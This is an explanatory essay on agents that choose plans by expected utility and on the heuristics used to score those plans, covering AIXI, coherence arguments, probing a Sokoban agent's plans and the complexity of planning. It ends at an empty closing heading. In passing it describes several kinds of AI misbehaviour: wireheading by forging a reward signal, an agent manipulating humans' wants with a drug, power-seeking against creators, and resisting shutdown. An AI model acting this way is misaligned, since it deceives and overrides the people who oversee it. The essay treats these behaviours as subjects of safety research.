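# Agents that choose plans by utility, and the limits of the heuristics that judge those plans

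## What does it mean to have a utility function over plans?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a delivery robot. In one standard model, a goal-directed agent considers several courses of action, predicts where each would lead, scores each outcome by how good it would be, and carries out the course of action with the highest score. Economists use versions of this model for consumers and investors, engineers build planning software on it, and much theoretical work on advanced AI starts from it.

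The full calculation is almost never feasible. Even a modest problem has more courses of action than a computer could list, and nobody can predict exactly what each would lead to. Working agents therefore rely on heuristics, which are estimates or rules that take less computation than the exact calculation and are sometimes wrong. When an agent chooses the plan with the best estimate, errors in its estimates affect its choice. To see how, we have to distinguish what a plan seems to be worth, what it is actually worth to the agent, and what the agent's builders hoped for.

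### The parts of the model

An *action* is a single thing the agent can do at one moment, such as turning left. A *plan* (p) is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as "take the shortcut". A *policy* is a rule that picks each action based on what the agent has observed so far, such as "take the shortcut unless there is a barrier across it". The difference matters when anything is uncertain. According to *Planning Under Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent that does not know what its actions will do cannot just plan a sequence of steps, and should plan to react. A plan is a policy whose actions don't depend on observations, so most of what holds for choosing plans also holds for choosing policies.

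A *history*, h, is everything that happens from the start to the end of the period considered, including the agent's own actions. A *utility function*, U, gives each history a number, with higher numbers for better histories. The numbers represent which histories the agent prefers and how strongly, and need not measure pleasure or money. The agent needs the strength of its preferences to weigh risks. For example, someone may reasonably turn down a plan that usually goes brilliantly if it ends in catastrophe when it fails.

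One plan can lead to many histories, since the same actions can turn out differently. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, call these possible histories "chronicles" and treat a plan as a probability distribution over them. The expected utility of the plan is then an average, in which each history counts in proportion to its probability:

V(p) = Σ P(h | p) · U(h), summed over all histories h

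Here P(h | p) is the probability of h if the agent carries out p. When the probabilities are those of the actual environment, V(p) is the plan's *true value*.

The agent does not have those probabilities. What it has is a *world model*, its means of predicting what its actions will lead to, and an *evaluator*, whatever procedure gives a plan its number. The evaluator may be a formula, a learned network, a simulation or a human judge. The number it gives is the plan's *score*, S(p), and the choice rule is short:

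Carry out the plan p with the highest S(p).

V(p) does not appear in the rule. Designers intend S(p) as an estimate of V(p), but the agent acts on the estimate alone.

### A robot and a bridge

A delivery robot has a parcel to bring to a customer. Its utility function adds 10 for delivery, subtracts 1 for every hour, and subtracts 20 if the parcel is lost. The robot can take the road or a shortcut over an old bridge, which it believes will hold with probability 0.98.

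| Plan | What happens | Utility of the history | Probability, as the robot sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Delivery after 4 hours | 10 − 4 = 6 | 1 |
| Shortcut | Bridge holds, delivery after 2 hours | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.98 |
| Shortcut | Bridge fails, parcel lost, 2 hours gone | −20 − 2 = −22 | 0.02 |

The road scores 6. The shortcut scores 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−22) = 7.84 − 0.44 = 7.4, so the robot takes the shortcut.

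The score of 7.4 is an average over two possible outcomes, 8 if the bridge holds and −22 if it collapses. A single trip therefore can't prove the score right or wrong. The score is wrong if the real probability q that the bridge holds under this robot differs from 0.98. The true value of the shortcut is 8q − 22(1 − q), or 30q − 22, which equals 7.4 only when q is 0.98. Suppose the robot took its figure of 0.98 from an inspection report, and the timbers have rotted since. The true value has fallen, but the robot still compares 7.4 with 6 and may lose the parcel as a result.

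### What the number attaches to

People use "utility over plans" to mean different things. The agent may assign utility to the final state of the world, to the whole history, or to the plan itself.

Classical planning software mostly evaluated plans by their end state. A goal described the desired end state, and any plan that reached it was as good as any other. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three AI planning conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers with a planning algorithm and a clear definition of success; 55 of them used this simple model.

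Suppose the robot has a utility function of that sort, with 10 for a parcel at the customer's door, −20 for a lost one and nothing for time. The road now scores 10 and the shortcut scores 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, so the robot takes the road. Its beliefs about the bridge haven't changed. It makes the opposite choice only because it no longer values saving time.

Haddawy and Hanks trace a family of such failures to the end-state model, which cannot represent deadlines, conditions that must hold throughout (such as keeping the freezer cold all afternoon), partial success, or the fuel a plan uses. They also report from their earlier work that picking the plan most likely to reach the goal always agrees with picking the plan of highest expected utility only if the utility function has two values, one for success and one for failure. Anyone who cares about degrees of success, or about the resources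 a plan uses, needs a utility function with more than two values. The textbook chapter similarly notes that an agent whose only goal is to avoid injury in a car accident would never get into a car or walk down a pavement.

The end state can include a clock, in which case the hours count after all. If it includes a complete log of events, it no longer differs from the history. The distinction therefore depends on how much U takes into account.

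Utility over whole histories handles all of these cases, but it can make planning harder. Haddawy and Hanks point out that a planner can use a goal to identify relevant actions, whereas an arbitrary utility function offers no such guidance. In the worst case, the planner has to build complete plans, generate every possible outcome of each, and compare them, because it can't tell how promising a partial plan is. Utility over histories is also very permissive. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history above every other.

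On the literal reading, the number belongs to the plan itself. Suppose a dispatcher has stored a table in the robot's memory: shortcut 7.4, road 6. If the robot treats the table as an estimate of expected utility, the table is still just an evaluator, perhaps an outdated one. But if the table is the robot's utility, the bridge could collapse tonight and the shortcut would still be worth 7.4 tomorrow, because the robot gets everything it wants when it commits to the plan, and nothing that happens on the way affects the number.

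So a plan's value depends on the world when utility is defined over end states or histories, but not when a number is attached directly to the plan. The world affects V(p) through P(h | p). If the bridge is weaker, the probabilities change, and V(p) changes with them. However, a history includes the agent's own actions, and a utility function could depend only on those, for example by giving a point for each left turn. If the agent is sure to complete the plan, this is equivalent to attaching a number directly to the plan. For the world to matter, U has to depend on something besides the agent's actions. The useful sense of "utility over plans" is therefore a derived one, in which the agent has a utility function over histories and each plan gets its value from the histories it might lead to.

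### AIXI, the model with unlimited computation

In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined decision theory with a general theory of prediction to describe an agent of this kind with unlimited computing power, now known as AIXI. In each cycle, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) uses chess as an example, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

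AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, so it considers every program that could turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards, which covers every computable environment. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ). This heavily favours simple explanations, since ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. As observations come in, AIXI discards each program whose output contradicts them. Its world model is the weighted mixture of the remaining programs. AIXI uses this mixture to calculate the expected total of future rewards for every possible next action, and takes the action with the highest total.

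The order of that calculation shows that AIXI chooses a policy. Scoring a fixed plan means choosing all the actions first and then averaging over what might happen. Hutter's formula alternates between choosing an action and averaging over the possible responses until the end of the lifetime, with each choice depending on the responses so far. This never gives a lower score than the fixed plan, because an agent that can react to responses can still take the actions in the plan.

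According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. In a particular environment, some other agent may well do better. For example, a robot that came with the right answer about the bridge would beat an AIXI robot that still had to find out.

AIXI makes no arithmetic mistakes and skips no options, but its score for a course of action is an expectation under the *mixture*, while the true value is an expectation under the one environment it is actually in. The two can differ, especially early on, when few programs have been ruled out. Even with unlimited computation, AIXI can be uncertain which environment it is in. It also still assumes that the true environment is among its hypotheses. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian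 agents such as AIXI typically function well only if this is true. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses include no environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it. *From AGI to ASI* reports that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that can reason about such environments.

Nobody can build AIXI because it is uncomputable, which Hutter called the model's major drawback in the original paper. He later described AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Scaled-down approximations exist, and one learned to play Pacman, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The full version is an upper limit, useful mainly for showing which difficulties remain when all the practical ones are gone.

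### From rewards to utility over histories

AIXI's utility is a sum of rewards that it receives from outside, as part of what it perceives. Suppose the customer's door sends the robot a signal worth 10 on delivery. A robot that maximises this signal has an incentive to learn to send it to itself without making the delivery, which researchers call *wireheading*.

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over interaction histories, which the agent itself applies to the futures it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses Dewey's term for such an agent, *observation-utility maximiser*, and describes how this change makes the wireheading problem vanish. A reward-driven agent, by contrast, keeps working against each attempt to stop it from wireheading.

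When the robot considers the plan "forge the signal", it predicts the history that would follow and scores that history with the utility function it has *now*. The history contains a forged signal but no delivered parcel, so it does not score 10. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates the contrast with an old philosophical thought experiment about a machine that would give its user pleasant delusions for life. A reward learner would enter the machine, but an agent that applies its own utility function to the state of the world would not.

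In Hutter's and Dewey's papers, a "history" includes only the agent's actions and observations, not everything that happens. A robot whose utility depends on camera images might therefore be satisfied by a photograph of a delivered parcel held in front of the lens. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses this by having the agent first infer a model of its environment from its observations and then compute utility from that model. The photograph then raises utility only if it leads the agent to infer that the parcel was delivered.

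*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), published fourteen years after Dewey's work, gave a rigorous version of AIXI with a general utility function in place of rewards. The motive was partly safety. An agent that maximises rewards may seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they choose, so a utility function that the user can specify looks attractive. The mathematics requires conditions that the bridge example meets implicitly.

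There has to be a best option. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that may press a button once, at any time step t, for a utility of 1 − 1/t. It should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Expected utility also has to exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that if utility has no upper or lower limit, an agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability has no defined expected utility for any policy. The proof needs some assumptions, one of which de Blanc calls perhaps not so plausible. The problem arises because utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink across ever less likely hypotheses.

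A utility function over histories also has to assign values to histories that end early. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at each step, while a risky one pays 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the interaction before the payment. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If everything after the end counts as zero, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also study a rule that treats the missing part as unknown and fills it in with the worst rewards that could have occurred, here 1 per step. Under that rule the risky policy is worth 4/3, so it becomes the better choice. The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in the value of a truncated history, which somebody has to decide. That decision was easy for the robot, because a collapse subtracts 20 plus the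 two hours and nothing afterward counts.

### Two gaps

The robot's choice can go wrong in two separate ways. First, the score S(p) can differ from the robot's own utility V(p). In the rotten timbers example, the robot values the right things by its own standards but is mistaken about what the shortcut will bring. A rough formula or a badly trained network can also make the score differ from the utility, even when the robot's beliefs are sound.

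The other gap is between the agent's utility and what its designers wanted. Suppose that villagers cross the old bridge on foot, and that each crossing by a loaded robot cracks it a little further. The designers would mind this a great deal, but the utility function covers only delivery, hours and the parcel. Let q be exactly 0.98, so that the score equals the true value. The robot takes the shortcut, which is the right choice given its utility function, but the designers get a result they never wanted.

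We can tell the two gaps apart by giving the robot better information about what its plans will lead to. This shrinks a gap between score and utility, so once the robot learns about the timbers it may well choose the road. But a gap between utility and the designers' wishes doesn't shrink, because the robot can learn all about the villagers and still give them no weight. The robot may even do more harm, since predicting better makes it better at getting what its utility function rewards.

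"What the designers wanted" is too simple when several people have a stake. *Planning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a company that sells a medical diagnosis program to a doctor. The advice might reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor or the patient. They may differ on how much discomfort a slightly longer life is worth, so a program that matches its designers' wishes perfectly can still serve the patient badly.

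Dewey's paper also proposes a way to address the designers' gap, one that blurs the distinction between the two gaps. The designers give the agent a range of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. The agent scores a history by averaging the candidates' utilities, weighted by how probable the evidence has made each candidate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim of such *value learning* as serving a true utility function that the agent does not know. If that unknown function counts as the agent's own utility, a mistake about the villagers becomes a mistake in the score, of the same kind as a mistake about the timbers, and evidence can correct it.

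That would be a real gain, but people still have to write the rule for evidence, so part of the old problem remains. *Embedded Agency* says it is still difficult to specify a learning process that doesn't lead to other problems. Its example is an agent that correctly works out that what it should value lies in what humans want, and then tries to make humans easier to satisfy by changing what they want, for instance with a drug.

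## Does this model describe real goal-directed agents?

The delivery robot had a utility function because we gave it one. People, animals and most trained neural networks don't come with one written down, so the model may not describe them. The evidence comes partly from observing agents' choices and partly from examining the internal processes that produce them.

### The argument from sure losses

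The best-known case for the model starts from preferences. Imagine an agent choosing between *lotteries*, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
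- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that an agent that breaks the axioms harms itself. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses a standard example in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller is now $150 poorer and, if their preferences stay the same, would make the trip again. Such a cycle is called a money pump because someone selling the tickets could keep collecting money from the traveller.

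Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, concluded from arguments like this that a highly capable agent should look to us like an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals. He reasoned that if humans can easily spot a way in which an agent wastes value, strong enough optimisation should remove it.

The case is weaker for completeness than for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No single utility for B fits this pattern, because it would have to equal the utilities of both A and A+. Now suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. If it turns down the first swap, it ends up with A when it could have had A+. The discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, an essay on incomplete preferences, describes a "Caprice Rule" that lets an agent keep the gap in its preferences and still avoid this loss, as long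 as it looks ahead and notices that the two swaps are available in sequence. So an agent can lack a utility function and still be safe from this kind of pump.

### A utility function for anything

A more basic objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, starts from how permissive utility over histories is. Take any policy, however pointless, and define a utility function like this:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

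Following the policy now gives a utility of 1 with certainty, and no other policy can do better. The construction works for a chess champion, a robot that only twitches, and the traveller, who may value histories that contain a round trip. The claim that an agent maximises some utility function over histories therefore rules out no behaviour, so nobody can use it alone to predict what the agent will do next.

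Ngo gives several reasons why allowing only utility functions over momentary states of the world doesn't repair the model. The restriction is meant to make the traveller's circle a mistake, since it leads from San Francisco to San Francisco at a cost of $150. But like the end-state goals of classical planning, it excludes sensible aims, such as writing a book that at least one person reads in every one of the next thousand years. Records get lost or falsified, so no single moment need contain enough information to tell whether that happened. The restriction also doesn't show that the trip was irrational. Someone who has gone round the circle is older, has new memories and may be sunburned, so the end state differs slightly from the starting state. To call the trip irrational, we have to decide that those differences don't matter, and the axioms don't specify which differences do.

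The axioms also concern preferences at a single point in time. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function, although he accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably want to preserve its own. He later added a note saying that he no longer thinks his two definitions of coherence over time are useful, but still supports the overall argument.

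Shah's construction succeeds against the bare claim, but its utility function is a copy of the policy. To write it down, we need to know what the agent does after every possible history, and 100 yes-or-no observations already allow about 10^30 sequences. The delivery robot's utility function fits on one line and lets us predict what the robot will do in situations we have never seen. The shortcut was worth 30q − 22 and the road 6, so the robot should switch to the road when its estimate of q falls below about 0.933. If it still takes the shortcut when its estimate is 0.8, the hypothesis that it maximizes this utility function is wrong.

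A *simple* utility function thus makes risky predictions. Shah accepts a version of this. He expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write out must be fairly simple. He also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he denies that the theorems prove it.

Other replies try to explain where simple goals would come from. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI is graded on later results during training, strategies that run in circles get poor grades, so training removes a preference for circular histories. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace argues that the coherence arguments at least describe an incentive. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent values and maximising the expected total, so an inconsistent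 agent has a reason to become more consistent. Her reply applies only to an agent that already cares about something, which the twitching robot does not. Yudkowsky's depends on how developers choose to train their systems. Both seem plausible to me as claims about the AI that companies want to build, but they are empirical claims and need evidence about actual agents.

### What researchers find inside trained agents

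Some systems fit the model because engineers built them to. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns a model of its environment, uses it to search through sequences of moves, and picks a move with the best predicted long-run result. In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a more general architecture of this type. A learned world model predicts the outcome of a candidate sequence of actions, a cost module rates that outcome, and the agent looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, where cost is the negative of utility.

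*Model-free* agents are a harder test because they learn by trial and error which actions work, without being given a separate component for predicting the environment. If they still end up predicting and comparing the outcomes of plans, the model describes more than just the agents built to implement it.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that the predicting half is unavoidable for a certain class of agents. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals are built from simple pieces, such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", which can form a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between sequences. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, and for every goal of depth up to n it must satisfy

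P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent achieves it).

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 80% of the time.

The proof gives a procedure for inferring the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.7 when the robot pushes it. We offer the robot two goals for its next 100 pushes, to have the door open more than k times or at most k times, and let its first move show which it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches near k = 70, so we can infer the 0.7 without touching the door. The estimate is slightly imprecise because near the switching point both goals are about equally likely to be met, and an imperfect robot may choose either. The number of openings typically varies by about 4.6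 in 100 pushes, which is 4.6 percentage points, and by about 46 in 10,000 pushes, which is less than half a percentage point.

The model recovered from an agent is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues show that, for small δ and large n, the error in each recovered probability is at most of order δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it meets the bound for long enough goals. When they applied a version of the procedure to trained agents, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

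The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the full current state, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It therefore does not cover a bridge that collapses for good. The *relative* error can also be very large for an unlikely transition, so an agent can meet the bound without having learned much about the 2% of cases where the bridge fails. For agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about the probabilities.

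The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to compare plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly for this use. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A box pushed into a corner may be stuck there, which can make the puzzle unsolvable. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

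They first trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted whether and in which direction a box would next be pushed off it. The probes predicted far better from the network's internal activity than from the picture of the board alone. Across the whole board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

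Bush and colleagues next watched the network develop its routes. It extended them forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels it started with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the routes decoded with the probes predicted its later actions more accurately.

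A probe might still detect something that doesn't affect behaviour, so they also tried changing the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probes' own vectors to the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the correct direction. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with vectors from untrained, random probes.

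| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route: trained / random | Agent pushes the box the long way: trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans cause the behaviour. The evidence that the network *evaluates* plans is less direct, mostly examples of it abandoning routes and its improvement with extra time. Nobody has found a number inside the network that functions as S(p). Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

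### Plans that cannot be ranked one by one

The philosopher John Pollock accepted that rational agents choose plans, but he thought the rule for choosing them was wrong. In *Against Optimality* he first defends plans against the older view that an agent should choose one action at a time. In his example, an agent with a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Of the single trips available, carrying both loads may have the highest expected value, even though it could damage the truck's springs. But if there is time for two trips, the agent should carry the gold and the silver separately. Carrying only the gold makes sense because it is part of that plan.

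Comparing plans in the same way causes trouble, because we can nearly always reverse a ranking by adding an unrelated errand to the losing plan. Suppose an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices, and delivery is worth 10 at office 1 and 8 at office 2. If recharging its battery is worth 5, then delivering to office 2 and recharging scores 13, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging scores 15, but some still longer plan will beat that too. The rule "adopt a plan only if no competing plan scores higher" therefore permits almost no plans.

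Pollock argues that a real agent, such as a rover on an unexplored planet, can't limit itself to comparing complete plans that cover everything it will ever do. Such plans would avoid the problem because no errand could be added to them, and AIXI in effect compares them using its unlimited computation. But the rover keeps learning things and acquiring new goals, for instance when a sandstorm approaches, and it can't redo all its planning each time. It has to make many small plans for separate purposes, and the rule cannot rank those.

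His alternative, "locally global planning", keeps the small plans but judges each by how much it changes the value of everything the agent already intends to do. Suppose the office robot already plans to recharge. Adding the delivery to office 1 raises the value of its whole set of plans by 10, and adding the delivery to office 2 raises it by 8. Recharging no longer affects the comparison, because it is in the set either way. Interactions between plans also affect these values. If office 2 is next to the charger and going there saves a trip worth 4, that delivery adds 12 and becomes the better choice. The agent can keep improving the whole set without having to find the best possible one.

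Pollock's proposal departs from the model less than his paper's title suggests, because the robot still scores its options and takes the one with the higher score. The difference is that it now scores changes to its plans, and each score depends on what else it has planned. Pollock also allows that the simple rule may work in a narrow, carefully designed setting, such as that of a mail-delivery robot. Our robot, with one parcel and two routes, is in that kind of setting.

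### Caring about more than the outcome

An agent that compares plans may still not compare them by their outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes gives three apparent reasons why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their designers intend. One reason concerns "consequentialist preferences", which are preferences about the future state of the world. Byrnes thinks an agent could also have other preferences, such as a preference for being helpful or for humans to remain in control.

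A delivery robot might prefer not to cross anyone's land without asking. It would wait twenty minutes at a farm gate for an answer, even if crossing without asking would go unnoticed and get the parcel there sooner. To represent this preference, a utility function over histories only has to subtract something for each crossing made without asking. Ngo similarly argues that people who follow moral rules, or try to act as a good person would, care about how things happen, and that almost everyone does so to some extent.

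The choice rule still holds, but some well-known predictions do not follow from it. Many arguments that capable AI systems would gather resources or resist being switched off assume that the systems care mainly about distant outcomes, since resources and survival help with almost any such outcome. A robot that cares enough about asking permission has a reason not to take resources without it. The predictions therefore need a separate argument that the agent's preferences are about outcomes. An AI might develop such preferences if it is trained only on whether it completed the task.

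### Goals without scores

Ngo's more recent *On Goal-Models* (2026) instead suggests thinking of a goal as something like a world model that represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they give a number to every possible world, but the usual examples depend on only a few simple features, such as how much people consume. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but might have no answer when asked to choose between a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral and a 60% chance of another. The architect keeps making whatever changes seem to bring the building closer to the ideal.

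Abram Demski distinguishes between *selection* and *control*. An agent that selects compares several options and picks one. An agent that controls, such as a rocket locked onto a target, checks whether it is on course and corrects, without working out how bad a miss to the left or right would be. Ngo thinks control describes agents best when they are already near their goal. A chief executive may mostly be keeping a company on a steady course, whereas a school student who wants to become one has to choose between very different routes based on how likely each is to succeed. Ngo suggests that the criteria for such choices come from another control process, in which people adjust their lives to fit their idea of who they are.

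Ngo describes the proposal as fairly inchoate, and says he doesn't know exactly what a world model is either. One reader's comment on *On Goal-Models* offers a working example, the *decision transformer*, a network trained to predict recordings of agents, such as people or programs playing video games. To use it, we specify that the player eventually wins and have it predict the player's next move. It has no utility function and compares no plans, yet it plays reasonably well with little computation. It doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to a win, because it predicts what a typical winner does, which can include habits that don't help winners win.

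### How much of the model a real agent needs

Even if all these objections hold, the model still explains why new information or different values can change an agent's choice, as with the robot at the bridge. An agent that has no preferences about most possible histories, never lists all its plans, and spends most of its time correcting its course still has to choose at some point. The student chooses a career, the rocket's operators choose a target, and the robot chooses between the bridge and the road.

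No working agent has a complete utility function or searches through every plan. These idealisations help us reason about the fork, but an agent can make the mistake with the rotten timbers without them. It only has to estimate the value of two plans and act on the one with the higher estimate.

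## Why must an agent use heuristics, and how much can their errors cost?

The delivery robot had only two plans to compare, and we had already worked out what could happen under each. A robot that has to find its own plans has far more to compare. If it can take ten actions at each step and looks thirty steps ahead, it has 10^30 plans to choose from. At ten million plans a second, scoring them all would take about 3 × 10^15 years, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

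### Why exact planning fails

Much of that work is unnecessary because many plans lead to the same situation. The robot ends up with the same load whether it picks up parcel A or parcel B first. Route-finding methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm therefore search through *states*, which are complete descriptions of the situation at one moment. The algorithm finds the shortest route to the nearest state, then to the next nearest, and so on until it reaches the goal. It stores only the shortest route to each state.

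Usually there are too many states as well. In *Computational Models of Planning*, Geffner (2013) considers problems described by yes-or-no variables, such as whether a certain parcel is in the van. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible states. Thirty variables allow about a billion states, which a computer can handle, but a hundred allow more than 10^30.

Even a cleverer method that avoided visiting most of the states would have limits. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple planning language called STRIPS. A STRIPS problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts the goal requires, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Although nothing in these problems is random or hidden, Bylander proved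 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete question is at least as hard as every other question in the class. Nobody has found a method that answers such questions quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

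Simpler actions don't make the planning problem much easier. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each it is still NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as a large family of puzzles and scheduling problems that have no known fast solution. Nobody knows whether it is harder than those problems.

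Uncertainty makes planning even harder. Suppose the robot can't see the full state, its actions have random results, and it may take any number of steps. Then the question of whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. If we limit the number of steps, an algorithm could in principle answer it by trying every plan.

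All of these results are about the hardest cases. Geffner points out that they only rule out a planner that efficiently solves every problem from every domain. A planner may still solve infinitely many problems, including all the ones a particular agent will ever meet. For example, anyone can rearrange towers of toy blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new towers, which takes at most about twice as many moves as the best plan. The results imply that a very capable AI would need shortcuts that fail or run slowly on some problems, but the PSPACE-completeness of planning doesn't show that such an AI couldn't plan well.

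### Estimates from easier problems

One good shortcut is to solve an easier problem first. In *Heuristics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that many familiar estimates are exact answers to a *relaxed* problem, with some of the rules removed. For example, the straight-line distance between two cities is the length of the best route for someone who can ignore the roads. In a sliding-tile puzzle, adding up how many squares each tile is from its place gives the exact number of moves needed if tiles could slide over one another. Geffner's *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* describes how planning research built on this idea.

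The search algorithm A* combines such an estimate with the cost so far. For each state s that it has reached but not yet explored, it calculates

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest known way to s and h(s) is the estimated cost from s to the goal. It always explores the state with the lowest f(s) next. Geffner uses the example of a trip from Los Angeles to New York. Dijkstra's algorithm, which has no estimate, finds the best route to Mexico City first because Mexico City is closer. A* mostly explores places in the direction of New York. If h were perfect, A* could go straight to the goal, and if h were zero everywhere, it would do the same as Dijkstra's algorithm.

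A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, the first complete route that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. If A* selected a route of cost C when a lower-cost route existed, some unexplored state would lie on that better route. Because h doesn't overestimate, that state's f would be below C, so A* would have explored it first. Estimates from relaxed problems are admissible if we solve the relaxed problem exactly, since removing rules can't raise the cost of the best solution.

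Planning programs can relax a problem without human help. A common way is to ignore everything that actions make false. For example, suppose a robot at location 3 has to do one job at location 1, another at location 2, and then return. This takes five actions: three moves and two jobs. In the relaxed problem, the robot still counts as being at location 3 after it leaves, so it never has to return and needs only four actions. The FF heuristic, one of the most widely used in planning, is based on this relaxation.

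People also plan by considering a few constraints at a time. Someone fitting a delivery into a busy week looks for a free hour, then chooses a depot near wherever the van will be, and leaves the exact route until later, instead of listing and comparing complete plans for the week. Choosing the hour rules out a huge number of plans at once, and each remaining choice is a smaller planning problem.

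Such heuristics often depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with a trip to any address, and looking for a free hour first helps with any errand when time is short. An agent can therefore use a *general-purpose search* procedure to plan for a wide range of goals without learning new heuristics for each one. But the agent can also reuse a bad heuristic for many goals. If the robot's map shows a rotten bridge as sound, the mistake affects every errand across the river.

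### Learned estimates and judges

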